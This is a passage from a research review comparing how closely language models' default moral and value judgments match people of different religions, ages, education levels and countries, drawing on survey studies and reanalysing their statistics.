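### Affiliation, practice and strength of belief

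Studies measure religion by which faith people belong to, how often they attend services or pray, or how religious they say they are. No American study appears to have tested which of the three best predicts how much people disagree with current models.

The AllFaith survey provides some evidence about self-described religiosity. A model gives everyone the same default answer, so when people who are more religious expect more religious content, the answer falls further short of their expectations. Wingate and colleagues also recorded affiliation, but they don't break down the results by it, and they didn't ask how often people attended services. Their data therefore can't show whether a committed Catholic and a committed evangelical expect the same thing, or whether attendance matters more than affiliation.

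The evidence on verdicts is older and mixed. In OpinionQA, the gap by religious attendance was wider than the gap between Protestants and atheists for one of OpenAI's tuned models and narrower for its successor. All these differences were tiny.

Weekly churchgoers and people who rarely attend differ widely on abortion law, so a broad label such as "Christian" covers people whose views a given answer would fit very differently. A narrower label can work well, as the gap between white evangelicals and atheists shows. A reasonable guess is that attendance or strength of belief predicts disagreement with a model better than broad affiliation does, but not necessarily better than specific denomination.

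### Religious people's use of chatbots for moral advice

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that religious people do not avoid asking chatbots about morality, which makes these differences matter more in practice. The researchers registered their hypothesis in advance. They surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, all recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

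People reported how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, from 1 ("never") to 7 ("once a day or more"). The table shows how strongly their answers correlated with two measures of religion.

| Measure of religion | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How religious people said they were | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| How often they prayed and attended services | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Religious practice predicted advice-seeking somewhat better than religious self-description did. The link with practice remained after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. In both surveys, each additional point on the seven-point scale of prayer and attendance was associated with about 0.3 more points on the advice-seeking scale. The correlations are modest, and the largest accounts for only about 11% of the differences between people in advice-seeking.

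The main reason seems to be that religious people ask for moral advice more often in general. People who frequently prayed and attended services also made more frequent use of the 13 other sources that Zheng and colleagues asked about, none of which was specifically religious. In the first survey, religious practice had almost no link with chatbot use once the researchers accounted for how often people sought moral advice, how open-minded they were about moral issues and how far they regarded chatbots as moral authorities. Believers therefore seem to use chatbots in addition to the people they already consult.

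Default answers omit religion and meet religious users' expectations least often, yet these users seem to ask for moral guidance more than other people do. The mismatch therefore probably arises more often than religious people's share of the population would suggest. But many of them can also consult a priest, a congregation or their family, which may limit the influence of any one answer.

Each survey covered a single point in time, so the surveys can't show that religious practice causes people to consult chatbots. People reported their own behaviour, and may have under-reported using chatbots if they thought their church would disapprove. Zheng and colleagues caution that seeking advice isn't the same as following it. Believers who work on websites like Prolific may also be more comfortable with chatbots than other believers are, particularly older ones.

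Some believers are uneasy about turning to chatbots for religious guidance. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed online discussions, describes a person who sought faith-based guidance from a chatbot when prayers seemed to go unanswered, and who found it worrying that the chatbot helped. Others warned that chatbots tend to reinforce what users already prefer, whereas religious teaching is supposed to challenge them. The FaithfulBench results give that warning some support. Stating the user's faith was enough to get a faithful first answer, but the models still gave way when the user pushed for something else.

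## Age and education in judgments of concrete cases

In OpinionQA, the gap between the youngest and oldest Americans was never much more than 0.03, and education made a similarly small difference. But few of its questions involved judging what a person had done. In other studies, people and models judged particular acts or decisions, such as lying to a friend or swerving a car. These studies usually conclude that models judge as young, well-educated people do. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, mainly because few older or less educated people took part.

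### Volunteers' ratings of everyday conduct

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) made the widest comparison. Its 612 volunteers came from LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. They rated how acceptable the conduct was in 300 short descriptions, giving 11,294 ratings in all. The descriptions came from Social Chemistry, a 2020 dataset of everyday social and moral norms that paid online workers had labelled. The selection favoured controversial descriptions, such as "telling a woman what to do" and "questioning your sexual orientation".

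For each group of volunteers, the researchers averaged the ratings of each description and correlated the averages with the verdicts of two models, GPT-4 and Delphi. The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in 2021 and had trained it specifically to give moral verdicts. The table shows the results for most of the groups.

| Group | Number of ratings | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Education** | | | |
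| Pre-high school | 406 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| High school | 2,183 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| College | 4,489 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Graduate school | 1,116 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Professional school | 460 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| PhD | 709 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| **Age** | | | |
| 10–20 | 3,360 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 20–30 | 4,066 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 30–40 | 870 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 40–50 | 655 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 50–60 | 308 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 60–70 | 204 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
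| 70–80 | 68 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| **Religion** | | | |
| Christian | 1,969 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Muslim | 319 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Jewish | 204 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hindu | 201 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Buddhist | 189 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| **Where they had lived longest** | | | |
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
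| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the models align mainly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. But agreement didn't rise steadily with education. People with a PhD agreed with GPT-4 slightly less than people with a high school education did, and graduates of professional schools agreed with it least.

As with the smaller religions in OpinionQA, small samples may explain some of the low figures. College-educated volunteers gave about 15 ratings per description, whereas graduates of professional schools gave about 1.5. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable an average of k ratings is when a single rating has reliability α:

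R(k) = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

A rough value for α is 0.48, the college-educated volunteers' agreement with one another on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reliability R is then about 0.93 for 15 ratings and 0.59 for 1.5. A correlation shrinks with the square root of reliability, so a group with exactly the same views as the college-educated but only 1.5 ratings per description would have an expected correlation with GPT-4 of 0.69 × √(0.59/0.93), or about 0.55. The actual correlation for graduates of professional schools was 0.49, so the number of ratings could account for most of the gap between them and the college-educated. The same calculation gives about 0.59 for people with a PhD, whose actual correlation was 0.61, and about 0.53 for the least educated, whose actual correlation was 0.59.

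The age gap is just as doubtful. Volunteers in their fifties gave about one rating per description. If they had shared the views of people in their twenties, their expected correlation with GPT-4 would be between 0.50 and 0.56, depending on how evenly the ratings were spread. The actual correlation was 0.60. These estimates are rough, but they leave little evidence in this study that GPT-4 agreed less with older or less educated people. The significance tests don't help, because they test whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether two groups differ from each other.

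The groups also combine people from all over the world, so the education results don't only reflect differences within countries. If the less educated volunteers came more often from Latin America, for instance, a difference between countries would look like a difference in education. Many of the volunteers with little education were probably still at school, since more than a third of the ratings came from people aged 10 to 20. Their views are a poor guide to those of a 60-year-old who left school early.

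Country seems to matter more than education or age, with GPT-4's correlations ranging from 0.47 to 0.74 across groups of countries. The figures for Latin America and for African and Islamic countries come from few ratings. But Confucian countries had only about a sixteenth as many ratings as English-speaking countries, and their correlation with GPT-4 was about the same. Christians and Muslims were almost equally close to GPT-4. The results include no figure for people without a religion, so believers can't be compared with non-believers.

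### Delphi and the people behind its verdicts

Delphi is a less typical model than GPT-4, but researchers know more about where its judgments came from. Its makers trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments, which they compiled from five existing datasets, including Social Chemistry. Paid online workers supplied the judgments in all five.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, describe these workers as generally young, white and college-educated, with low to middle incomes. This is partly an inference, because for some of the datasets the only information reported about the workers was that they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The other datasets came with some demographic details, which were consistent with what larger studies had found about American workers on the site. Those studies also found that liberals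 were overrepresented, but none of the five datasets recorded workers' politics.

Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi three standard morality questionnaires. Because Delphi could only classify an input as good, bad or neutral, they reworded each statement several times and counted how often its answers supported a given principle. In the first questionnaire, its answers favored personal autonomy over religion or community. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, it scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. In the third, which measures utilitarian thinking, its answers always supported counting everyone's welfare equally and never supported harming someone for the greater good.

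Fraser and colleagues then looked for the kind of person who answers as Delphi does. Earlier research had found that younger Americans rely more on autonomy, older people endorse more of the moral foundations, and educated people care less about loyalty, authority and purity. Democrats were more likely to value everyone's welfare equally, and Republicans to accept harm for the greater good. They conclude that Delphi's morality resembles that of "young, liberal, highly-educated Westerners", a group much like the people who had labelled its data.

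They had predicted roughly this result, which counts in its favour. But they didn't compare Delphi's answers directly with those of any group, so the conclusion depends on matching a general profile to group averages from other studies. The third questionnaire doesn't support the claims about age and education, because the research they cite found that neither was related to its scores. The low score for loyalty is also hard to interpret. Delphi agreed with every statement in the second half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so the researchers instead measured how firmly it rejected mild contradictions such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", which someone deeply loyal to their country could accept.

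Delphi's judgments of concrete cases fit the profile less well. Fraser and colleagues gave it five stories about disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dead dog. People whose morality centres on autonomy tend not to condemn such acts, but Delphi labelled all five wrong. It also labelled as wrong 11 of the 16 breaches of custom in Clifford and colleagues' vignettes, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, which people had considered barely wrong.

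Its verdicts also changed between versions. An early version called abortion murder, according to press reports, and version 1.04 called it acceptable. A software update reversed this verdict, so it can't be explained entirely by who labelled the data.

Santy and colleagues compared Delphi's judgments with those of actual people, which partly tests Fraser and colleagues' conclusion. By age and education, Delphi's judgments correlated most with those of people in their twenties and the college-educated, as that conclusion would predict, but those two groups also gave the most ratings. The largest age group among Social Chemistry's original workers was 30 to 39, yet volunteers in their thirties agreed with the dataset's labels less (0.66) than those in their twenties did (0.74). These results therefore give little support to the idea that a dataset reflects the age of the people who labelled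 it.

### American raters and eleven later models

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) avoids mixing countries, because all its raters lived in the United States. It used 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, such as "You should always help out your family with money". A quarter came from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, and the rest from a forum for confessions, an advice column and a collection of short stories about daily life.

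In the original dataset, 50 people from a pool of 100 had judged each of these rules. Galarnyk and colleagues obtained the raters' demographic details from the dataset's creators. In August 2024, they asked 11 models to judge the same rules, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3.1. For each rule, they counted the steps on a five-point scale between the model's answer and a group's most common answer, then averaged these distances for each group.

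Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Nine were closest to people with a bachelor's degree, and the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to people without one. Galarnyk and colleagues also say the models align with wealthier people. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three were closest to the poorest group.

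The education result may again come from group size, since 62 raters had a bachelor's degree and 38 did not. The most common answer in a larger group depends less on a few unusual raters, so a model whose answers roughly match what people think will tend to be closer to it. All 11 models were also closest to people who had never married and people without children, who were also the larger groups. It would be odd if marriage and parenthood both made people's judgments differ more from those of every model, so group size may explain these results too.

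The age result is harder to explain in this way, because only 26 raters were aged 18 to 29 and 38 were in their thirties. It is probably the best evidence from cases that models are closer to young adults than to other Americans. But it is weak evidence about old people, because no rater was over 69 and only 11 were over 50, about five or six of whom judged each rule. The ranking of groups also doesn't show how far apart they were, and the raters agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

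Another difficulty is that the question asked what portion of people probably agree with the rule. A model could estimate public opinion accurately and still give quite different advice when a user asks for its own verdict. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so the raters' answers probably reflect their own opinions in part, but it isn't clear that a model's answers do. Galarnyk and colleagues also counted a refusal as the greatest possible distance. When the largest Llama model refused to answer about the rule "It's okay to have an abortion", its score fell with every group, whatever the group thought.

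### Newer collections of everyday dilemmas

More recent studies use far more cases, but most lack information about who judged them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collects 22,451 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole", all from the second half of 2024. It keeps the full distribution of readers' verdicts instead of only the majority verdict, so it can show whether a model is more certain than people are. Its demographic details come from the posts themselves, so they describe the people in the dilemmas and not those judging them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from early 2025, also with verdicts from the forum's readers.

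Studies that recruit their own participants can record their age and education. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) combines dilemmas from psychology and Reddit in several languages, records demographic details of the people who judged them, and compares moral preferences across languages. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which tests models' moral competence, recorded age, education, religion and country in two experiments with almost 600 people each. Only about 5% of these participants were over 65, so even a large gap for that age group would be hard to measure.

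*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) includes no human answers to its scenarios and leaves demographic differences to later work. No 2025 or 2026 study of everyday dilemmas seems to report how closely current models' default answers match those of people of different ages or education levels within one country. Recruiting a few hundred people over 65 to judge existing Reddit cases would fill much of this gap and cost far less than a new national survey.

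### Whom a self-driving car should spare

The Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose which of two groups a self-driving car kills, has a large sample. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) randomly varied features including the characters' age, sex, social status and number, and whether they were crossing the road legally, to estimate how much each one affected players' choices.

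The game collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's.

Nearly half a million players also reported their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues found that none of these traits had a sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences they measured. Every effect was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the largest was that more religious players were somewhat more inclined to save humans over pets. No trait reversed a preference, so older and younger players both favoured saving the young, as did conservatives and progressives.

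Differences between countries were clearer. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and stronger in Latin America. But the contrast depends on how broadly one groups the countries. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the same human data to compare seven pairs of groups, including Western and Eastern countries. People differed most by age and sex, while conservatives and progressives chose much alike.

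These results can't settle whether age matters in general. Kim and colleagues' "younger" group covers ages 18 to 21 and their "older" group 32 to 75, so this isn't mainly a comparison of young people with pensioners. The players were also mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match the population's age, sex, income and education, the main preferences hardly changed, but reweighting doesn't correct for differences between the few elderly people who played an online game and elderly people in general. The dilemmas also leave out the subjects that divide people most in surveys, such as abortion and assisted dying.

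Comparisons with models nearly all use the average player. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put thousands of these dilemmas to 75 versions of models and found that the larger ones were closer to people. He measured distance over all nine preferences together:

D = √[Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²]

Here mᵢ is the strength of a model's preference i and hᵢ is the strength of the average player's. A model with ten times as many parameters was typically about 21% closer to the average player. Kirgis thought he saw the opposite pattern in the moral foundations vignettes, but in many fewer models. The average player is a young, educated man, though, so a model could come closer to him without coming closer to the public. Even models that share people's preferences tend to exaggerate them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Takemoto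 in which models chose almost the same way every time in cases where people were divided.

No study appears to have compared models' default choices with those of older, religious or less educated players. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between three models' default choices and the average player's, which was 0.85 for GPT-4o, 1.02 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for Llama 2. They used persona prompts for their comparisons with particular groups.

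Even without the missing comparison, we can tell that no model is much closer to conservatives or to progressives in these dilemmas, because the two groups agree too closely, as they do on extramarital affairs in the Pew survey. The main difference is between the models and people in general.

### Age and birth cohort

In most of these studies, older and younger people may differ because people change their moral judgments as they age, or because each generation keeps the judgments it formed when young. A study carried out at a single time can't separate these explanations, because everyone who was 70 in 2020 was born around 1950. Surveys repeated over decades, such as the General Social Survey, can help by comparing the answers that people born in the same years give at different ages. Even then, events that change everyone's views at once make it difficult to separate the two explanations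 completely.

The size of the age difference also depends on the dilemma. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) asked younger and older adults about two versions of the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save five. About 65% approved of pulling a switch, and 27% approved of pushing someone off a footbridge. Neither result differed significantly between the age groups, though the study could have missed a small difference. Delphi also approved of the switch and rejected the push, so its answers to these two dilemmas don't show whether it judges more like younger or older adults.

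Whether models share the outlook of a generation or of young people in general affects what one should expect of future models. Galarnyk and colleagues compared answers that models gave in August 2024 with human ratings from late 2019 and early 2020. By August 2024, the raters who had been 18 to 29 were about 22 to 34. If the models shared that generation's outlook, models should stay close to those people as the people grow older. If they shared the outlook of youth, they should now be closer to people who were still children when the ratings were collected. Asking new raters of all ages about the same 400 rules would help to distinguish the two.

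## Gaps inside countries compared with gaps between countries

Two results in the previous section suggested that where people live may matter more than their age or education. GPT-4's correlations with volunteers varied more between groups of countries than between age groups, and players of the Moral Machine differed more clearly by country than by any personal trait. But neither study was designed to compare gaps within countries with gaps between them. Many studies examine between-country gaps, meaning differences in average agreement score between two countries' populations, and most treat each country as a single unit.

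Wightman and colleagues directly compared gaps inside countries with gaps between them, and describe their study as the first to relate models' values to social groups across several countries. They used the answers that 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel gave to the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They scored how much each person agreed with the default answers of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral.

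### Ten models and 30 countries

The researchers began with 47 questions about values and opinions. Twenty-one come from a short version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a test based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each item describes an imaginary person, such as someone who thinks it important to be rich or to follow tradition, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. The other questions cover trust, climate change, European integration, income differences, gender equality and attitudes to gay people. A few require a moral judgment, such as whether gay couples should have the same right to adopt as straight couples. No question covers abortion, assisted dying or divorce, so the study measures general outlook more than judgments on particular moral issues.

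The 15 traits include sex, generation, education, occupation, religious denomination, how religious people say they are, and several measures of wealth and hardship, but not party or ideology. The survey asks people to place themselves between left and right, but the researchers treated this as an opinion to compare with the models' answers. They then dropped it because at least one model always refused to answer. The study therefore can't show whether European conservatives are further from the models than European progressives.

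Wightman and colleagues calculated the group deviation of each group for every model and averaged the ten results. The table shows the gaps they report. The third column converts each gap into steps on a five-point question. The last two columns are a rough calculation, explained below.

| Groups compared | Gap in agreement score | Steps on a five-point question | Number of categories | Typical gap among that many random countries |
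|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.45 | 30 | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims or Eastern Orthodox | 0.051 | 0.26 | 9 | 0.065 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.045 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.025 |

The models agreed most with people in Scandinavia and central Europe, and least with people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Among religious groups, Muslims had the lowest scores, 0.035 below the average for all respondents. People who were more religious agreed with the models less than non-religious people did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that religious respondents more often hold traditional views on gender and homosexuality, while most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

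Agreement with the models rose with education, with a noticeable jump between people with a master's degree and those with a doctorate. This is better evidence about education than the volunteer studies, because the sample is large and each country's respondents are weighted to resemble its population. People with higher incomes, white-collar jobs or financially secure childhoods also agreed more. The unemployed agreed less, as did people who don't see themselves as part of their country's ethnic majority, who were 0.01 below the average.

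Agreement with the models shows no consistent pattern by age. On average over the ten models, agreement was lowest for the youngest and oldest generations, but the models differ in which generations they are closest to, so an older European might agree unusually closely with one model and unusually little with another. These results give little support to the claim that models judge as young people do, a claim that was already weak for the United States.

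Some results don't fit the idea that models share the moral judgments of young, urban graduates. People living on farms or in the countryside scored 0.0145 above average, the highest of any type of place. People who spent the least time online and those who spent the most both scored well. Wightman and colleagues suggest that heavy internet users may have written more of the text that models learn from, but have no explanation for the scores of the lightest users.

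### Are these gaps large?

Half a step on a five-point question can be a substantial gap between groups of people, because they are usually quite similar. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compared people by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination on 22 variables. The answers of two groups overlapped by 93% on average, and their averages typically differed by only a twentieth of the scale. The gap between two groups' scores can't exceed the Wasserstein distance between their answers, once that distance is divided by the same number used for the scores. A gap of 0.09 between two countries is therefore substantial by the standards of such comparisons.

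The choice of model makes an even larger difference. Average agreement with all respondents ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference nearly twice the gap between Bulgaria and Sweden. Part of the difference between the models may come from Opus 4.7's tendency to choose the middle of the scale.

Bulgaria and Sweden are the extremes of 30 countries, whereas the comparison of men and women has only two categories. The highest and lowest of 30 countries will usually differ more than two countries picked at random, so the last column of the table scales the Bulgaria–Sweden gap down to the gap expected between the highest and lowest of a smaller number of countries. The scaling assumes that country averages follow a bell curve, in which case 30 of them will typically span about 4.1 standard deviations, nine will span 3.0, four will span 2.1 and two will differ by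 1.1.

On this fairer basis, countries still differ more than social groups do, but by less than in the headline figures. The religious gap is about 80% of the gap among nine random countries, and the gap in financial comfort is about 85% of the gap among four. Only the gap between men and women remains much smaller than a gap between countries.

Comparing averages also leaves out how much people within each group differ. Based on the published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, two people picked at random from the same country would typically differ by almost 0.06 in their agreement with the model. That is more than the gap between the average Protestant and the average Muslim, and about two-thirds of the gap between the average Swede and the average Bulgarian.

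### Giving every country the same social make-up

Sweden's high score could simply reflect its people's education and wealth. To test this, Wightman and colleagues asked what each country's average would be if its population had the same mix of traits as the whole sample.

They first trained a program to guess people's countries from their 15 traits. It chose the right country 35% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guesses among 30 countries, so the traits do reveal a good deal about where someone lives. The researchers then gave each person this weight:

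w(p) = s(p) / P(c | x)

Here s(p) is the person's ordinary survey weight, and P(c | x) is the estimated probability that someone with that person's traits x lives in that person's country c. The rarer someone's traits are in their country compared with the rest of the sample, the more that person counts. For example, a Muslim in a country with few Muslims would count for more, and someone with traits typical of that country would count for less.

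Weighting barely moved the country averages closer together, which suggests that social make-up explains little of the gaps between countries. The standard deviation of the 30 country averages fell by about 5% on average across the ten models. The largest fall was for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143, and the smallest was for DeepSeek V4, from 0.0231 to 0.0228. For six of the ten models, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

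The method gives enormous weight to people whose traits hardly ever occur in their country, because it divides by a tiny probability. The researchers limited these weights by treating any probability below 1% as 1%, which affected 4.6% of respondents. They also tried leaving such people out. The broad order of the countries stayed the same, but some individual results changed considerably. Israel started about 0.02 below the average and rose almost to it when low probabilities were raised to 1%, but stayed near its original position when those people were left out.

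A more serious weakness concerns religion, the trait with the widest gap. The reweighting made countries more alike on every trait, but Wightman and colleagues report that sizeable differences in religious denomination remained. Weighting can't easily remove these differences, because a handful of Orthodox Swedes, however heavily weighted, are a poor substitute for a mainly Orthodox country. The test therefore gives strong evidence that education, income and age structure don't explain why the models are closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians, but weaker evidence about religion.

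### Predicting individuals' scores

The second test asks how well a person's country and traits predict their agreement with a model. The measure is variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ[A(p) − Â(p)]² / Σ[A(p) − Ā]²

A(p) is a person's actual agreement score, Â(p) is the predicted score, and Ā is the average over everyone. R² is 0 if the predictions are no better than giving everyone the average, and 1 if they are perfect. To keep the method from memorising the data, the researchers divided the respondents into ten parts and predicted the scores in each part using only the other nine.

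They made predictions from country alone, from the 15 traits alone, and from both. The results varied by model:

| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% (Mistral Large) to 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6), with the other eight models between 15% and 22% |
| All 15 traits | about the same as country alone, or less |
| Country and traits together | 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) to 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

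The country someone lives in therefore predicts agreement, on its own, at least as well as 15 facts about their social position. This result is better evidence that country matters than the gap between Bulgaria and Sweden, which compares two extremes.

Traits still matter once the country is known. For Claude Opus 4.7, country alone explains at most 22% of the variance, while country and traits together explain 42.8%, so traits add at least 20 percentage points, about as much as country explains. Knowing a Pole's education, income and religion would therefore help predict how well she agrees with Opus 4.7 roughly as much as knowing that she is Polish. For DeepSeek V4, traits add between 6 and 13 points.

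All this information still leaves more than half of the variance unexplained for every model. Some of it is probably noise, since people's survey answers vary from day to day. The rest reflects differences between people with the same recorded characteristics.

The researchers also compared a simple method, which adds up the effects of each trait, with one that can detect combinations, such as a trait that matters only in some countries. The second method did only moderately better when it used both country and traits, and hardly better when it used traits alone. They conclude that traits have largely similar effects across Europe. Research on people's own values has produced conflicting results. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Miles and Yeh, which found that the effects of demographic traits varied significantly between countries, and a 2020 study by Vilar and colleagues, which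 found that culture made little difference to the effects of age and gender.

### A different result for basic values

How much country matters depends heavily on the questions. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 items from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, country explained much less of the variance, both in absolute terms and relative to the traits, for the GPT and DeepSeek models and both versions of Mistral Medium. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still predicted agreement much better than traits did.

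The researchers suggest that questions about wider issues partly measure a country's political climate and media. This seems plausible, because whether someone trusts strangers or worries about climate change may depend on what has happened in their country, while wanting to succeed or to help friends probably depends less on it. But the basic values are so abstract that two people can share them and still disagree about what to do. Someone who values caring for others could support or oppose assisted dying for that reason.

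Moral questions are more concrete than "it is important to be humble", but they depend less on current events than trust in the European Parliament does. The study can't show which of its two results applies to them. Country may matter a great deal for some moral issues because law and public debate differ so much, while religion may predict people's judgments better for others.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

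Wightman and colleagues combined respondents from all 30 countries before comparing groups, so the trait gaps in the table mix differences within countries with differences between them. Most Eastern Orthodox respondents live in the Balkans, Greece, Cyprus or Ukraine, while many Protestants live in Scandinavia, so the gap between these groups is partly a gap between places. If 0.051 is the full range for religious denomination, as the wording implies, Protestants agreed with the models at least as much as people with no religion did. That is odd, because agreement fell as religiosity rose, and where Protestants live is a likely explanation.

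Comparisons by financial situation have the same problem, because people who live comfortably are more common in rich countries. The researchers also compared each group with its own country's average, which avoids this problem, but they show those results only in a coloured chart.

Research on people's own values suggests that the country people live in doesn't explain the whole religious gap. *A Threat to the Occident?* compared Muslims, Christians and non-religious people within four West European countries, including Belgium, France and Sweden. In all four, Muslims cared most about tradition, conformity and security, followed by Christians and then non-religious people. The difference for Muslims was especially large in Sweden. If models give less weight to these values, Muslims in Sweden should agree with the models less than other Swedes do, even though Sweden is the country whose people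 agree with the models most.

Other features of the study probably make traits look less important than they are. Everyone's country is known, but 21% of respondents have no recorded income, 22.5% have no figure for time online and 12% have no recorded occupation. People also describe how religious they are in different ways. These errors and omissions make traits weaker predictors. The study also leaves out party and ideology, which matters more because party is among the widest divides on moral questions in the United States.

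Language could exaggerate the importance of country. People answered in their own languages, so any difference in how they understood a translated question looks like a difference between countries. The researchers cite evidence that the Portrait Values Questionnaire works similarly across Europe, but they offer less reassurance about the other questions. They also asked the models every question in English. Someone who writes to a model in Bulgarian might get a different answer, so the gaps between countries describe how closely the models' English answers match those of each population.

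The habit of choosing the ends or the middle of a scale may also vary by country. For two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, agreement clearly fell as people's answers became more extreme. Country explains the most for Opus 4.6, so these habits may account for some of its 27.8%. But country explains the least for Mistral Large, so they can't be the main reason that some models show larger country effects than others.

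The eight questions that the researchers dropped because of refusals could have affected both kinds of gap. The controversial ones might have widened the gaps between social groups, while those about institutions might have widened the gaps between countries, so the effect on the comparison is hard to guess. The researchers also repeatedly resampled the models' answers, which changed some of them and removed up to four more questions. The absolute scores moved considerably, but the gaps between groups stayed about the same. Chance variation in the models' answers is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps, but the effect of the eight missing questions remains unknown.

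### Do people's values differ more within nations or between them?

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three surveys, the largest of which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, competence and relationships with others. Only values to do with conformity appeared to be shared within a national culture and to distinguish it from others. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

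In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using the World Values Survey. They averaged people's values within towns and regions, and found that nations accounted for most of the differences between these averages. Grouping people by language, ethnicity, religion or social position added very little. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field, with individuals scattered around its centre.

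Both results can be true, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Suppose that 10% of the variance in some value lies between nations and 90% between individuals within them. For single people, nation then explains 10%. For averages of n randomly chosen people from the same nation, it explains

B / (B + W/n)

where B is the variance between nations and W is the variance within them. With groups of 100, this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.009), or about 92%. Nothing about the people has changed. In reality, towns also differ from one another for other reasons, which would lower the figure, and Akaliyski and colleagues found that such differences were small.

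They argue that researchers should study averages because culture is by definition collective. Some of the same researchers later took a more conciliatory view in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024), which describes the study of societies and the study of individual minds as two traditions with different principles and aims.

Whether to judge a language model's fit by averages or by individuals depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know whether a chatbot suits its population as a whole needs the average. But when a user asks about her own dilemma, her nationality is a poor predictor of how well a default answer will fit her. The R² figures from the European study are the better guide to users' experience because they describe individuals. The gaps in the study's table are differences between averages, so they make groups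 look more separate than they are.

Religion is the most likely of these divides to cross national borders. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) analysed answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. It used the Cultural Fixation Index, a measure adapted from population genetics that gives the differences between groups as a share of all the differences between people. A value of 0 means the groups answer alike.

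Within and across countries, people who shared a religion and a similar level of commitment to it resembled one another more than people who differed in these respects. This held even when the researchers left out questions about religion. Non-religious people in different countries also shared some values. Nationality still predicted cultural traits better than religion did. According to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders* (2021), Christians, Jews and Buddhists were fairly similar to the non-religious in many respects, while Hindus and Druze differed from them much more.

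The size of the gaps between countries also depends on the survey's questions. *Religion and global cultural diversity*, a preprint that uses the same index, reports that the importance people give to religion varies between countries five to ten times as much as the importance they give to family, politics or work. A survey with many questions about faith will therefore show wider gaps between countries than one about family life.

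These findings fit the European results fairly well. Nation is the best single predictor, religion also matters, and individuals vary widely within both. The findings also suggest that the agreement gaps come largely from differences between people, since a model's single default answer fits some people better than others.

### Models compared with the world's countries

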